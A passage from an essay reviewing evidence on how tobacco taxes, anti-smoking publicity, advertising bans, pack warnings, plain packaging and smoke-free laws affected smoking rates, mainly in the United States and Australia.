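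Ordinary price elasticities cannot explain the fall in revenue. As long as the elasticity is between 0 and -1, a higher tax brings in more money, because the extra tax on each pack more than makes up for the lost sales. Either Australians had become far more sensitive to price than nearly all studies suggest, or many of them had stopped buying legal cigarettes.

The second explanation is much more likely. Daily smoking among Australians fell from 11% in 2019 to a little over 8% in 2022–23, but legal sales fell much further over the following years than even that fast decline could explain. Some smokers cut down or switched to vaping, and many evidently moved to the illicit market.

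The practical limit on a tax depends on how easily smokers can get untaxed cigarettes. When these are hard to get, a higher tax mostly reduces smoking. Once ordinary shops sell them cheaply, a further increase mostly gives smokers another reason to buy them, and the government loses revenue. The government can then step up enforcement or cut the tax. Canada cut its taxes in 1994, which made smuggling less profitable but also made legal cigarettes cheaper. Australia's experience is not a good argument against higher taxes in countries where cigarettes are still cheap and smuggling is rare.

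### Whether the tax is unfair to the poor

The most common moral objection to cigarette taxes is that they are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people. The tax on a pack is the same whoever buys it, and in the United States people with low incomes are now nearly three times as likely to smoke as people with high incomes.

The main reply is that poorer smokers respond more to price. Gruber and colleagues found that lower-income Canadians were much more price-sensitive than others. Suppose the price rises by 10%, and the elasticity is -0.8 for poorer smokers and -0.2 for richer ones. Richer smokers as a group then spend about 8% more on cigarettes, while poorer smokers spend about 1% more. Poorer smokers also get more of the health benefit, because more of them quit or cut down.

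Whether this answers the objection depends partly on why people smoke. On the standard economic view, someone who gives up cigarettes because of the price has lost something they preferred to have, so a strong response to price does little to answer the objection. But many smokers want to quit and fail. A tax can help them control their smoking, and Gruber and colleagues argue that cigarette taxes may therefore be less regressive than they seem.

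I find this reply persuasive for people who quit, but not for poor smokers who carry on. They pay the whole increase out of a small income, which an average for their income group doesn't show. The reply is also weaker if Callison and Kaestner are right that adults now respond very little, since the tax would then mostly take money from people who keep smoking. Governments could spend some of the revenue on helping poorer smokers quit, so that at least some of the money goes to the people who pay most of it.

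### How soon a tax works, and for how long

Some of the effect of a tax increase is almost immediate, because smokers face the new price the next time they buy a pack. Sales figures can exaggerate the first drop if people stock up before the tax rises. The effect on starting takes much longer to show up in the adult smoking rate. Aungkulanon and colleagues estimate that about 5% of non-smoking Thai men aged 15 to 19 start each year, compared with 0.1% of those aged 30 or over. A tax that discourages starting therefore mainly affects the young, and it takes decades for them to replace older generations who smoked more.

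Aungkulanon and colleagues modelled what would happen if Thailand raised its tobacco taxes and prices by 15% every year from 2015 to 2025. They assumed a price elasticity of -0.5, with half of the response coming from quitting and a stronger effect on people under 25. The model predicted that 36.1% of men would smoke in 2025, compared with 37.8% if nothing changed. This was the largest reduction from any single measure they considered, but the rate would still be far above Thailand's target of 29.2%.

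The effect of a single tax rise also fades. If the tax is a fixed sum per pack and prices in general rise by 3% a year, the tax loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years. Rising incomes weaken its effect further, because cigarettes become more affordable even if their real price stays the same. Aungkulanon and colleagues cite one case in which cigarette prices rose by 8.7% after inflation and consumption still increased. To discourage smoking as much as before, a government has to raise the tax at least as fast as inflation, and faster if incomes are growing.

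## Information, advertising bans, warnings and plain packaging

Taxes can reduce smoking even among people who know nothing about its dangers. Publicity, advertising bans and pack warnings work by changing what people know about cigarettes and how often they see them promoted. Their effects are harder to measure than those of taxes, because a news story or television advertisement usually reaches the whole country at once, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. They also fit partly under both the policy view and the custom view, since a government that publicises a danger acts deliberately but depends on people changing their minds.

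### The 1964 report

Surgeon General Luther Terry released his advisory committee's report on Saturday 11 January 1964. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Reducing the Health Consequences of Smoking* (1989), officials chose a Saturday to avoid a sudden reaction on Wall Street, and they shut reporters in an auditorium for 90 minutes to read the report. The committee, which had more than 7,000 articles to draw on, concluded that smoking caused cancer of the lung and larynx in men, probably caused lung cancer in women, and was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. It called for "appropriate remedial action" but left others to decide what that should be.

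The first large studies were fourteen years old when the report came out, so its authority mattered more than its novelty. Terry had let medical organisations, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, veto any proposed committee member. He also ruled out anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States*. This made it hard for cigarette companies to dismiss the verdict as the work of campaigners. The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, though other publicity probably caused some of that change.

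Cigarette sales fell at once. Large tobacco distributors estimated that they sold 8 to 10% less in January 1964 than a year earlier, according to Time's *Tobacco Symptoms of Slump*, and cigarette tax receipts fell by 2% in Arizona and 14% in Illinois. New Yorkers bought 194.2 million packs that month, down from 203.8 million the January before, according to Press' *Smoking Falls Off After U.S. Report* (1964). Comparing one January with another allows for the usual dip in sales after Christmas.

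The scare reduced cigarette sales only briefly. Sales at a chain of tobacco shops in Chicago fell 10% in the week after the report and had recovered four weeks later, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare Whats Happened to It* (1965). National sales began to recover within three months and were back at the previous year's level before the end of 1964, according to Time's *Tobacco Back to High Levels* (1964). Manufacturers sold 505.0 billion cigarettes in 1964, 2.2% fewer than in 1963, but 521.1 billion in 1965, according to official figures in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy's *History of Tobacco Regulation*. In Britain, sales had dropped sharply in 1962 after the Royal College of Physicians' report, then reached a new high the following year.

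Most statistical studies of such events find that consumption fell by 3 to 8% in the year of the event, according to *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the 1989 report. Many researchers think consumption then returned to its earlier trend, but some think part of the drop lasted. In Switzerland, publicity campaigns after the American report seem to have cut consumption by 10 to 13% at first, and most of that drop appears to have been permanent.

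American smoking prevalence behaved differently from sales. It began to fall in 1965, by about half a percentage point a year, and kept falling.

### Who responded

In the mid-1960s, Americans smoked at similar rates whatever their education. In 1966, about 34% of college graduates smoked, as did about 37% of people who had not finished high school. By 1987, the rate among graduates had halved to about 16%, while the rate among the least educated had barely moved. Warner (2004) reports that by the early 2000s, fewer than 10% of graduates smoked, compared with over 30% of the least educated.

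Both groups could see the same headlines and pack warnings, so the information alone cannot explain this gap. Graduates may have trusted the science more, known more people who were quitting, or found it easier to quit. The campaign relied mostly on informing people for its first decade, and it did the most for those who were already better off.

Publicity may also have done more to stop people from starting than to make smokers quit. Among American men born in the 1920s, 70% smoked at the group's peak. The peak was 58% for men born in the 1940s and 42% for those born in the 1950s, who were still children in 1964. Warner's estimates also support this idea, but less clearly. He calculated that without the campaign, the share of men who smoked in 1985 would have been 28 percentage points higher among those born in the 1950s and 9 points higher among those born in the 1900s. As a proportion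 of the people still smoking, though, the effect was not consistently larger in the younger groups.

Women's smoking hardly fell until the late 1970s, but Warner and his colleague Murt saw progress even in the flat rate. Women had been taking up smoking quickly since the Second World War, following the path men had taken two or three decades earlier, so the rate stayed flat only because many women quit or never started. Warner and Murt's argument assumes that women would otherwise have kept copying men, which seems plausible but can't be checked.

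### Free replies to cigarette commercials, 1967 to 1970

The first government measures after the report were mild. Eleven days after its release, the Federal Trade Commission proposed strict limits on the images and wording of cigarette advertisements, but it dropped the proposal after Congress passed a law requiring a warning on packs.

In January 1967 John Banzhaf, a lawyer acting as a private citizen, asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, to apply the Fairness Doctrine to cigarette commercials. This 1949 federal rule required broadcasters who aired one side of a controversial public issue to give the other side a reasonable opportunity to reply, free of charge if necessary. The commission agreed, and from July stations had to give "a significant amount of time" to anti-smoking messages. Its chief lawyer suggested informally that one message for every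 three commercials would be enough. From 1968 to 1970 the free airtime was worth about $75 million a year.

Congress then banned cigarette commercials from television and radio from 2 January 1971. Broadcasters no longer had anything to balance, so they no longer had to carry the replies, and the number of anti-smoking messages fell by almost 80%. The U.S. Surgeon General's 1989 report compares cigarette sales per person over the three periods:

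| Years | On television and radio | Change in sales per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–67 | Cigarette commercials, with replies only from July 1967 | +2.0% |
| 1968–70 | Cigarette commercials and free replies | -6.9% |
| 1971–73 | No cigarette commercials and few anti-smoking messages | +4.1% |

Sales fell while the replies were on the air and rose after most of them ended, even though the commercials had ended too. The simplest explanation is that the replies discouraged smoking more than the commercials encouraged it. Hamilton (1972) estimated that the replies cut consumption by 531 cigarettes per person a year, while the commercials raised it by 95. On those estimates, removing both would add 436 cigarettes per person a year, about a tenth of what the average adult smoked, but the actual rise was smaller.

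Warner's 1977 study also found a large effect, estimating that consumption in 1975 would have been 19.5% higher without the free messages and the publicity that followed them. That is most of the effect he attributed to the whole anti-smoking campaign. Other estimates for the messages alone range from no separate effect to about 14% of consumption.

Warner's 1989 reanalysis gives a range of 79 to 89% because it treats price in two ways. The lower figure uses the prices smokers actually paid, and the higher one assumes prices rose only with inflation. The small gap suggests that publicity did much more than price, but the "publicity" effect also includes smoke-free laws and changing social norms. To allow for addiction, the model carries part of each year's fall into the next. Repeated small shocks can therefore add up to a very large effect, but so can any error in the share carried over.

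The episode is not quite a natural experiment, because television reached the whole country and left no comparison group without the messages. It is still better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because any other explanation for the fall in sales also has to account for why sales recovered when the messages became rare.

The messages seem to have changed smokers' feelings about their own risk more than their general knowledge. In 1966, 85% of adults already believed that smoking was dangerous, and the share had risen only to 87% by 1970. Over the same period, the share of smokers who worried about their own health rose from 47% to 69%. New warning labels and other publicity may have contributed.

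The evidence that the messages made adults quit is weaker. Adult smoking prevalence fell in a nearly straight line from 1965 to 1985, with no extra drop while the messages were on the air. Perhaps they mostly led smokers to smoke less. Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981) found an effect among teenagers, however, whose smoking rate was 3 percentage points lower than in the 16 months before the messages began. The effect had weakened by the second year.

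Surveys from this period may also exaggerate the response. Between 1966 and 1970, total cigarette sales fell by 1%, but the number of cigarettes that people reported smoking fell by 9.5%. Warner suggested that the messages had made smokers less willing to admit how much they smoked. The surveyors' switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews may also have contributed.

### The 1971 broadcast ban

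In July 1969 the cigarette companies had themselves offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law so they could all stop together. If Hamilton's estimates are right, they stood to gain, because their commercials did little for total sales and withdrawing them would also remove the anti-smoking messages broadcast in reply, which hurt sales a lot.

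Researchers disagree more about the American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising than about any other event in the early campaign. Schneider, Klein and Murphy (1981) concluded that the ban increased smoking, mainly because companies saved money on advertising and could lower their prices. But cigarette prices rose faster than inflation in the first two years, and by the mid-1970s the companies were spending more on advertising than before the ban, even after adjusting for inflation. Other studies find that broadcast bans reduced smoking slightly. Lewit and colleagues estimated that the American ban had reduced teenage smoking by 0.6 percentage points by 1974. Several studies of a similar ban in Britain found that consumption returned to its previous level within two to five years.

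None of these studies could measure the effect on people who grew up without seeing a cigarette commercial. That effect could be the most important, but it would appear slowly, while many other things were also changing.

### Why partial bans do little

When a government bans cigarette advertising in one medium, companies can advertise in another. American companies spent about $1.0 billion on advertising and promotion in 1970 and $2.4 billion in 1986, at 1986 prices. They moved money from television to magazines and billboards, then increasingly to free samples, discount coupons and sponsored sports events and concerts. These promotions made up a quarter of the budget in 1975 and 60% in 1986.

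The broadcast ban may also have affected what people read about smoking. Warner and Goldenhar compared 39 magazines that took cigarette advertisements with 11 that did not, before and after the ban. The first group's income from cigarette advertisements rose more than eightfold after adjusting for inflation, and their coverage of smoking and health fell by 65%, compared with 29% in the other magazines. Editors and writers have also described cases in which fear of losing advertisers kept such articles from being published. If this happened often, the ban led magazines to publish fewer warnings about cigarettes.

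The best-known evidence on complete bans comes from Saffer and Chaloupka (2000), who compared 22 rich countries from 1970 to 1992. They found that a few restrictions had little or no effect, while a comprehensive set could reduce tobacco consumption by about 6%. Nelson (2003) studied similar countries but allowed for the possibility that governments ban advertising because smoking is already becoming less popular, and found no significant effect. But Blecher (2008) found that even partial bans reduced consumption in developing countries, though by less than comprehensive bans did.

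Studies of advertising spending within one country also have mixed results, but they may be weak evidence about the effect of bans. A company that already advertises everywhere gains few new smokers by spending another million dollars, and much of that money probably goes toward competing with other brands. So small changes in spending could have almost no effect on total smoking, even if removing all advertising would have a large one.

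Cigarette advertising probably encourages some people to start smoking, though the companies have long claimed that it only persuades smokers to switch brands. Critics usually reply that fewer than 10% of American smokers switched in a given year in the 1980s, and that the companies spent more on marketing than those smokers were worth. This isn't conclusive, because each company may have been spending to keep its existing customers. But it would be odd if images that could keep a smoker loyal to Marlboro had no effect on a fifteen-year-old deciding whether to start.

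By 1986 the American Medical Association wanted to ban all cigarette advertising and promotion. Calfee notes in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* that a ban would mainly have affected magazines and billboards. Congress did not pass one, and the constitutional protection of free speech would have made it hard to defend. Many other countries have since adopted comprehensive bans.

A meta-analysis by Saad and colleagues (2025) combined 16 studies of bans on tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship. People covered by bans had 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting, but the bans had no clear effect on quitting. If 20% of people would otherwise smoke, 20% lower odds would bring the rate down to 16.7%, rather than 16%. A new ban would probably achieve less, because some of the difference may come from the heavy cigarette taxes and smoking restrictions that often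 accompany advertising bans. The larger effect on starting is plausible, since established smokers want cigarettes even without advertising.

### Warnings on packs

The American warning introduced in 1966 was a line of small print on the side of the pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous" to health. From 1970 a firmer warning, in the Surgeon General's name, said that smoking "is dangerous". Four rotating text warnings replaced that one in the mid-1980s and have not changed since. Studies from that decade found that young people remembered cigarette brands and advertising themes well but paid much less attention to the warnings.

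Canada introduced large pictures of diseased lungs and mouths on cigarette packs in 2001, and many countries followed. Brewer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial that put either pictures or text-only warnings on the packs of about 2,100 American smokers for four weeks. During the trial, 40% of those who got pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of those who got text. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. Pictures therefore work better than text in the short run, but many people who quit for a week start again, and smokers may get used to the pictures.

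Estimates of the long-run effect of pictorial warnings differ by a factor of at least thirty. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compared smoking trends in Canada and the United States and estimated that the warnings would reduce American smoking by 0.088 percentage points. Huang, Chaloupka and Fong (2014) made much the same comparison but allowed for cigarette prices differently, and estimated that the Canadian warnings had reduced smoking by 2.9 to 4.7 percentage points. Both analyses are reasonable, so comparing the two countries can't settle how much the warnings reduce smoking.

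The FDA had planned to introduce pictorial warnings in 2012, but tobacco companies sued. A federal appeals court struck the warnings down, partly because the agency's low estimate left it with little evidence that they would reduce smoking. The FDA issued a new set in 2020. The companies sued again, and in January 2025 a federal court in Texas postponed the new warnings.

Tam, Jeon and colleagues (2021) simulated the effect of this delay in *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings*. They assumed that the warnings would reduce starting by 10% and increase quitting by 50% in the first year, and that the effect on quitting would shrink by a fifth every year after that. By the fifth year after introduction, quitting would be only 16% above normal. On these assumptions, warnings introduced in 2012 would have prevented 718,000 deaths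 by 2100. Introducing them in 2022 instead would prevent 539,000, which is 179,000 fewer.

That is a lot of people, but the 2022 warnings would prevent only about 4% of the deaths from smoking that the model predicts without them. Tam and colleagues based the assumed size of the effect on expert estimates, and they acknowledge that the true effect is uncertain. Under their less and more optimistic assumptions, the warnings would prevent between 275,000 and 794,000 deaths.

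### Australia's plain packaging

Since December 2012, Australia has required all cigarette packs to be the same drab olive-brown, with the brand name in a standard typeface and no logo, as Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco* describes. The reasoning is that branded packs still advertise cigarettes after a government has banned other advertising, because smokers carry them around and show them to other people.

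The Australian government's estimate comes from a 2016 analysis it commissioned from the economist Tasneem Chipty, who used a large, continuous survey of Australians aged 14 and over. Average smoking prevalence fell from 19.4% in the 34 months before the new packs to 17.2% in the 34 months after. Most of this fall would probably have happened anyway, so she estimated what the rate would have been without the new packs, given the existing trend, tobacco taxes and the make-up of the population. The actual rate was 0.55 percentage points lower than that, which is about a quarter of the total fall, or roughly 108,000 fewer smokers.

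The estimate combines the effects of plain packaging and larger pictorial warnings, because Australia enlarged the warnings from 30% to 75% of the front of the pack at the same time. Chipty could not separate the two. Both changes applied to the whole country, so her result depends on how well she projected the trend. A small error in that projection could account for much of an effect this size.

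Kaul and Wolf (2014), whose work Philip Morris International funded, used the same survey and found no evidence that plain packaging had reduced smoking among adults or teenagers. The funding is a reason to check their work, but the government also had an interest in its own result, since it was defending the law at the time. A more serious problem is that Kaul and Wolf had only about a year of data after the change. If a survey reaches 250 teenagers a month and 6% of them smoke, the monthly figure will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points through chance alone. Averaging a year of surveys reduces this error to about 0.4 points, which is still too large to reliably detect an effect of half a point. Their result is compatible with both Chipty's estimate and no effect.

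Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded in a 2017 review that plain packaging may reduce smoking, but it had limited confidence in this finding. That assessment still seems about right. An effect of half a percentage point is plausible and would be worth having because the measure costs governments so little, but it is too small to explain much of the long decline.

Opponents challenged the law in three places. Australia's High Court rejected tobacco companies' claim, by six judges to one, that the government had unlawfully acquired their trademarks. Philip Morris brought a case in 2011 under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong, but the tribunal dismissed it in 2015 because the company had restructured its business in order to use the treaty. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization. A panel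 ruled for Australia in 2018, finding that the measures helped to reduce tobacco use and restricted trade no more than necessary, and the organisation's appeal body upheld the result in 2020. After these rulings, other governments could adopt plain packaging with less fear of losing an expensive case.

### "Tips From Former Smokers" and the office that ran it

In 2012 the CDC began its first national advertising campaign against smoking, "Tips From Former Smokers", using money from the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. In the advertisements, people with smoking-related diseases described what had happened to them.

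McAfee and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 3,000 smokers before and after the first three months of the CDC's anti-smoking advertising campaign. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%, which they estimated as 1.6 million extra attempts nationwide and at least 100,000 lasting successes. This was only a before-and-after comparison, but in 2013 the CDC ran a stronger test, randomly choosing some local television markets to receive extra advertising. In those markets 38.9% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% elsewhere. Because the markets were chosen at random, other differences between them are unlikely to explain the result.

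Most attempts to quit fail, so the effect on prevalence is much smaller. In ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026), the head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites estimates that the advertising campaign helped more than 1 million Americans quit. The country has about 250 million adults, so a million fewer smokers lowers prevalence by 0.4 percentage points. Prevalence fell by more than 4 points between 2012 and 2018, so the campaign may account for around a tenth of the decline in those years, which is a good result for a single advertising campaign.

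In 2025 the Trump administration's cuts eliminated both the "Tips" campaign and the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which had run it. American smoking still fell that year, but that is weak evidence about whether the office was useful, because ending a campaign does not make people who have already quit start again. If the years after 1970 are a guide, the loss will show up first in cigarette sales and in fewer attempts to quit. The effect on teenagers may be hard to measure, because the office also helped run the national survey of their tobacco use.

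## Smoke-free laws and the change in what was acceptable

Smoke-free laws restrict where people can smoke, mainly to protect other people from secondhand smoke. They may also reduce smoking itself by making it inconvenient and by denormalizing it, so that people stop seeing it as ordinary and acceptable. Researchers have measured the effect of inconvenience fairly well in workplaces and less well in bars. The effect on attitudes is harder to measure because governments and employers often ban smoking when attitudes are already changing.

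### From private risk to harm to others

In 1962 Anthony Celebrezze, the US cabinet secretary responsible for health, said that telling citizens to stop smoking was not the federal government's proper role. On this view smokers were risking only their own lives, so the government's job was to make sure they knew the danger. Second-hand smoke undermined that argument, because the people breathing it had not chosen to.

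Non-smokers were complaining about smoke well before anyone had shown that it harmed them. In a 1970 survey described by the U.S. Surgeon General, 58% of men and 72% of women who had never smoked wanted fewer public places to allow smoking. More than three-quarters of never-smokers found it annoying to be near a smoker. The next year Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld called for a smoking ban in restaurants, theatres, aircraft, trains and buses, and described the right to smoke as a "right to pollute". His 1972 report was the first Surgeon General's report to treat other people's smoke as a hazard, but its evidence was limited mainly to findings that smoky rooms contained a lot of carbon monoxide and made many people uncomfortable.

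Stronger evidence came in the early 1980s. Takeshi Hirayama (1981) followed more than 90,000 non-smoking Japanese wives for 14 years and found that the wives of heavy smokers died of lung cancer about twice as often as the wives of non-smokers. Studies in Greece and the United States also found harm. Most of this evidence came from people who had lived with a smoker for years, so it was unclear how far it applied to offices and restaurants.

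By 1986 the Surgeon General, the US National Academy of Sciences and the WHO's cancer agency had all concluded that second-hand smoke carried some risk of cancer. The Surgeon General also concluded that separating smokers from non-smokers in the same air space reduced exposure but did not eliminate it. This finding supported complete bans over no-smoking sections, which had been the usual compromise.

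The risk to a bystander is small compared with the risk to a smoker. A 2006 Surgeon General's report estimated that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30%, while smoking multiplies it by at least fifteen. But people object much more to a risk others impose on them than to one they choose. Surgeon General C. Everett Koop wrote in 1986 that smokers' right to smoke "ends where their behavior affects the health and well-being of others".

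The health benefits of individual bans have been difficult to detect. Helena, a small city in Montana, banned smoking in workplaces and public places for six months in 2002. Sargent, Shepard and Glantz (2004) found that hospital admissions for heart attacks fell to 24, from an average of 40 in the same months of other years. Shetty and colleagues (2011) found no clear fall in data from across the United States. They also showed that comparisons of small areas produced large increases about as often as large decreases, so Helena's result could easily have been chance. *The Effects of Smoking Bans on Self‐Assessed Health* (Kuehnle and Wunder, 2016) found that non-smokers in Germany rated their own health more highly after the country's bans, while smokers did not.

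### How the bans spread

In 1973 Arizona became the first state to restrict smoking in some public places, and federal regulators ordered airlines to seat smokers separately. Connecticut restricted smoking in restaurants in 1974, and Minnesota required no-smoking areas in buildings open to the public in 1975. By the mid-1980s almost every state had some restrictions, though many still allowed smoking in one part of a room.

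The laws spread faster after the 1986 reports. Between 1985 and 1988 the number of American communities with smoking restrictions nearly quadrupled, to more than 300. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988 and extended the ban in 1990 to flights of up to six hours, which included nearly all domestic flights. Bars were generally among the last places to change. California's workplace ban took effect in bars in 1998, and in 2004 Ireland became the first country to make all its indoor workplaces smoke-free, including pubs.

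Many employers restricted smoking before the law required them to. *Do Workplace Smoking Bans Reduce Smoking?* (Evans, Farrelly and Montgomery, 1999) reports that 25% of American indoor workers had an employer that banned smoking in work areas in 1985, and 70% did by 1993. State laws restricting smoking at work covered only 14% of private-sector employees in 1985 and 43% in 1993. City ordinances may explain part of the gap, but many firms must have acted voluntarily. *Workplace smoking restrictions and support for smoking cessation in the USA* (Mai, Ha and Soulakova, 2019) reports that 94% of indoor workers had some restriction on smoking at work by 2010–11, based on the workers' own reports.

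### What workplace bans did

Evans and colleagues measured the effect of workplace bans on smoking using national surveys from 1991 and 1993 that included 18,090 people who worked indoors for an employer. In workplaces that banned smoking in all work areas, 21.5% of employees smoked, compared with 29.7% elsewhere. Adjusting for age, education, income, occupation, cigarette taxes and other differences reduced the gap from 8.2 percentage points to 5.7. Smokers who worked under a ban also smoked about 2.5 fewer cigarettes a day. In a separate survey of nearly 98,000 workers, the gap in smoking rates was slightly smaller, at 4.8 points.

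Even if the bans had no effect, these differences could arise because non-smokers prefer smoke-free employers or because firms that ban smoking attract healthier people. Workers at smoke-free firms were also more likely to wear seat belts, which is some sign of this. But when Evans and colleagues adjusted for seat belt use and other health habits, their estimate of the bans' effect hardly changed.

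The gap was largest among people who worked at least 50 hours a week and much smaller among those who worked less than 20, which makes sense if bans work by taking away chances to smoke. It was smallest among new recruits, though it should have been largest among them if smokers were simply avoiding smoke-free employers. The differences by length of service could, however, be due to chance. Large workplaces were more likely to ban smoking than small ones, and an analysis that relied only on this difference found a slightly larger effect. Together these checks make a fairly strong case that the bans themselves reduced smoking.

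The estimate also fits the national trend. Indoor workers made up about 70% of the workforce, and between 1985 and 1993 bans spread to another 45% of them. If the bans lowered the smoking rate in that group by 5.7 percentage points, the rate among all workers would fall by about 1.8 points. After adjusting for demographic changes, smoking fell by 1.7 points more among workers than among people without jobs, although the margin of error is wide. Smoking among workers fell by about 4.8 points in total, so workplace bans may explain a little over a third of the decline.

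Fichtenberg and Glantz (2002) combined 26 studies from the United States, Australia, Canada and Germany. They found that completely smoke-free workplaces reduced smoking prevalence by 3.8 percentage points and that the remaining smokers smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. Average consumption across all employees, including nonsmokers, fell by 29%, according to *A Comprehensive Tobacco Control Policy Program in a Mining Industry in Indonesia*. Complete bans had about twice the effect of partial ones. Fichtenberg and Glantz calculated that the United States would have to raise its cigarette tax from $0.76 to $3.05 a pack to reduce smoking as much as complete bans did.

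Other reviews mostly agree. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects* describes a review by Hopkins and colleagues that found a typical fall in smoking prevalence of 3.4 percentage points, with the middle half of the results between 1.4 and 6.3. But three of the eight reviews that looked at smoking behaviour found inconsistent evidence on prevalence or quitting. Many early workplace studies also had no comparison group, and combining studies doesn't remove weaknesses they share.

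### Why bar bans seem to have done less

Germany's 16 states began enforcing smoking bans in bars, restaurants and public buildings on different dates between August 2007 and August 2008, which created a natural experiment. In *One last puff?*, Anger, Kvasnicka and Siedler (2011) studied it using an annual survey of the same households. On average, the bans had no effect on smoking, but people who often went to bars and restaurants became less likely to smoke and smoked fewer cigarettes.

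In 2010, Anger and colleagues published a longer version with results for different groups. About 39% of people aged 30 or under smoked in 2006, and the bans reduced that share by nearly 3 percentage points. Almost 40% of this group went out at least once a week, compared with 16% of people aged 50 or over. In the six states with the strictest rules, the share of people smoking ten or more cigarettes a day fell by 2.4 points. But researchers who examine many groups are likely to find some effects by chance. *Does a smoking ban reduce smoking?* (Brüderl and Ludwig, 2011) found no effect at all using the same survey.

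The German study was a poor test of a strict ban. Every state except Bavaria let bars and restaurants set up smoking rooms, and many bars ignored the rules. In July 2008 the country's constitutional court ruled that parts of the laws discriminated against pubs too small to have a separate room. The study was also early. Most interviews took place in February and March, when even the oldest ban was only about half a year old.

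The evidence on Italy's 2005 ban covers a longer period and shows a similar result. *Smoking Ban Policies in Italy* found that tobacco consumption had fallen steadily since 2001 and did not fall faster after the law. In New Zealand, more smokers called the national quitline when a smoke-free law took effect, according to *A new national smokefree law increased calls to a national quitline*, but many of those callers probably went on smoking.

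Owyang and Vermann (2012) note that studies of workplace bans generally find larger effects than studies that score states or countries on all their restrictions. Part of the reason is probably that smokers spend more time at work than in bars. Somebody who smokes 20 cigarettes evenly over a 16-hour day would smoke ten during an eight-hour shift, or 50 in a working week. A bar ban might affect four or five cigarettes on a night out. Many workplaces were also smoke-free by the time bar bans arrived, so smokers had already made the larger adjustment.

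The two kinds of study also measure different things. Evans and colleagues compared workers after many had lived with a ban for years, while the German researchers looked for a change within months. Many of the American workplace bans were also voluntary. Employers are more likely to introduce a ban if they expect staff to accept it, whereas a law applies even where most people oppose it.

### How a custom can tip

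Two economists, Karine Nyborg and Mari Rege (2003), modelled how a law might change a custom. In their model, smokers decide whether to go outside when non-smokers are present. Going outside is inconvenient, but smoking indoors brings disapproval, which is stronger when most other smokers go outside. Smoking at the table seems rude if nobody else does it, but if everyone does, a guest who complains seems fussy.

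A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that going outside costs a smoker 3 units of inconvenience. Smoking indoors costs 5 units of disapproval if every other smoker goes outside, and proportionally less if fewer do. A smoker will then go outside if:

5 × (share of smokers who go outside) + expected penalty > 3

Without a law the penalty is zero, and the tipping point is 60% of smokers going outside. If 70% go outside, disapproval is 3.5, so the rest start going outside too. If only 50% do, disapproval is 2.5, and smokers go back to smoking indoors until nobody goes outside. Both extremes are stable, so two towns with identical residents could have opposite customs.

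A law with an expected penalty of 1 unit lowers the tipping point to 40%, so a town where 50% of smokers go outside moves to the considerate state. The law fails in a town where only 20% do. To move a town where nobody goes outside, the penalty would have to be more than 3 units. But once everyone goes outside, disapproval alone keeps them doing so, and the custom would survive even if the government repealed the law.

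The model combines parts of the policy and custom views. A modest law can change behaviour a great deal where custom is already close to the tipping point, and have almost no effect where it isn't. Real smokers differ in how much they mind going outside or facing disapproval, so an actual town might settle somewhere in between, or have only one stable state. The model also concerns where people smoke, so explaining a fall in prevalence requires the further assumption that people smoke less when they have to leave their friends to do it.

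### Whether quitting spreads between people

If smoking depends partly on what other people do, one person's quitting should make their friends more likely to quit. Christakis and Fowler (2008) looked for this effect by mapping the family, friendship and work ties from 1971 to 2003 among 12,067 people connected to a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts. When a husband or wife quit, the other was 67% less likely to smoke. The reduction was 36% when a friend quit, 34% when a co-worker in a small firm did, and 25% when a brother or sister did.

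Connected groups of smokers tended to quit at around the same time. Those who kept smoking moved towards the edges of their social network, with fewer ties to everyone else. Friends with more education also influenced each other more than friends with less, which may help explain why graduates quit much faster.

The main objection is that friends might quit around the same time without influencing each other, because people choose friends with similar habits and backgrounds, and friends see the same advertisements and pay the same taxes. Christakis and Fowler controlled for whether both people had smoked earlier, but this does not remove every similarity. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied similar methods to teenagers and found that acne, headaches and height seemed to spread between friends. Height can't be contagious, so the methods can produce false effects. Some influence between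 friends and spouses is still very plausible, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

Alamar and Glantz (2006) measured social pressure across American states. They scored each state by how many residents thought that places such as restaurants and bars should not allow smoking, then compared the scores with cigarette sales. After allowing for price, a 10% higher score was associated with 3.7% lower consumption. They estimated that consumption would fall by 15% if the whole country shared California's attitudes, about the same fall as a tax rise of $1.17 a pack would produce.

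Surveys from many countries also find less smoking where people disapprove of it more, as *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* notes. But lower smoking rates could also cause the disapproval, because non-smokers object to smoke more than smokers do. A state where many people have quit for other reasons will therefore score higher on unacceptability. The 3.7% figure probably reflects both the effect of attitudes on smoking and the effect of smoking on attitudes.

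### Opinion before and after a ban

Graham's claim that smoking laws could not have passed until customs had changed fits the United States in the 1970s quite well. Most never-smokers already wanted more restrictions in 1970, three years before Arizona passed its law. In 1983, when few places had banned smoking completely, 82% of non-smokers and 64% of smokers told Gallup that smokers should not smoke around non-smokers.

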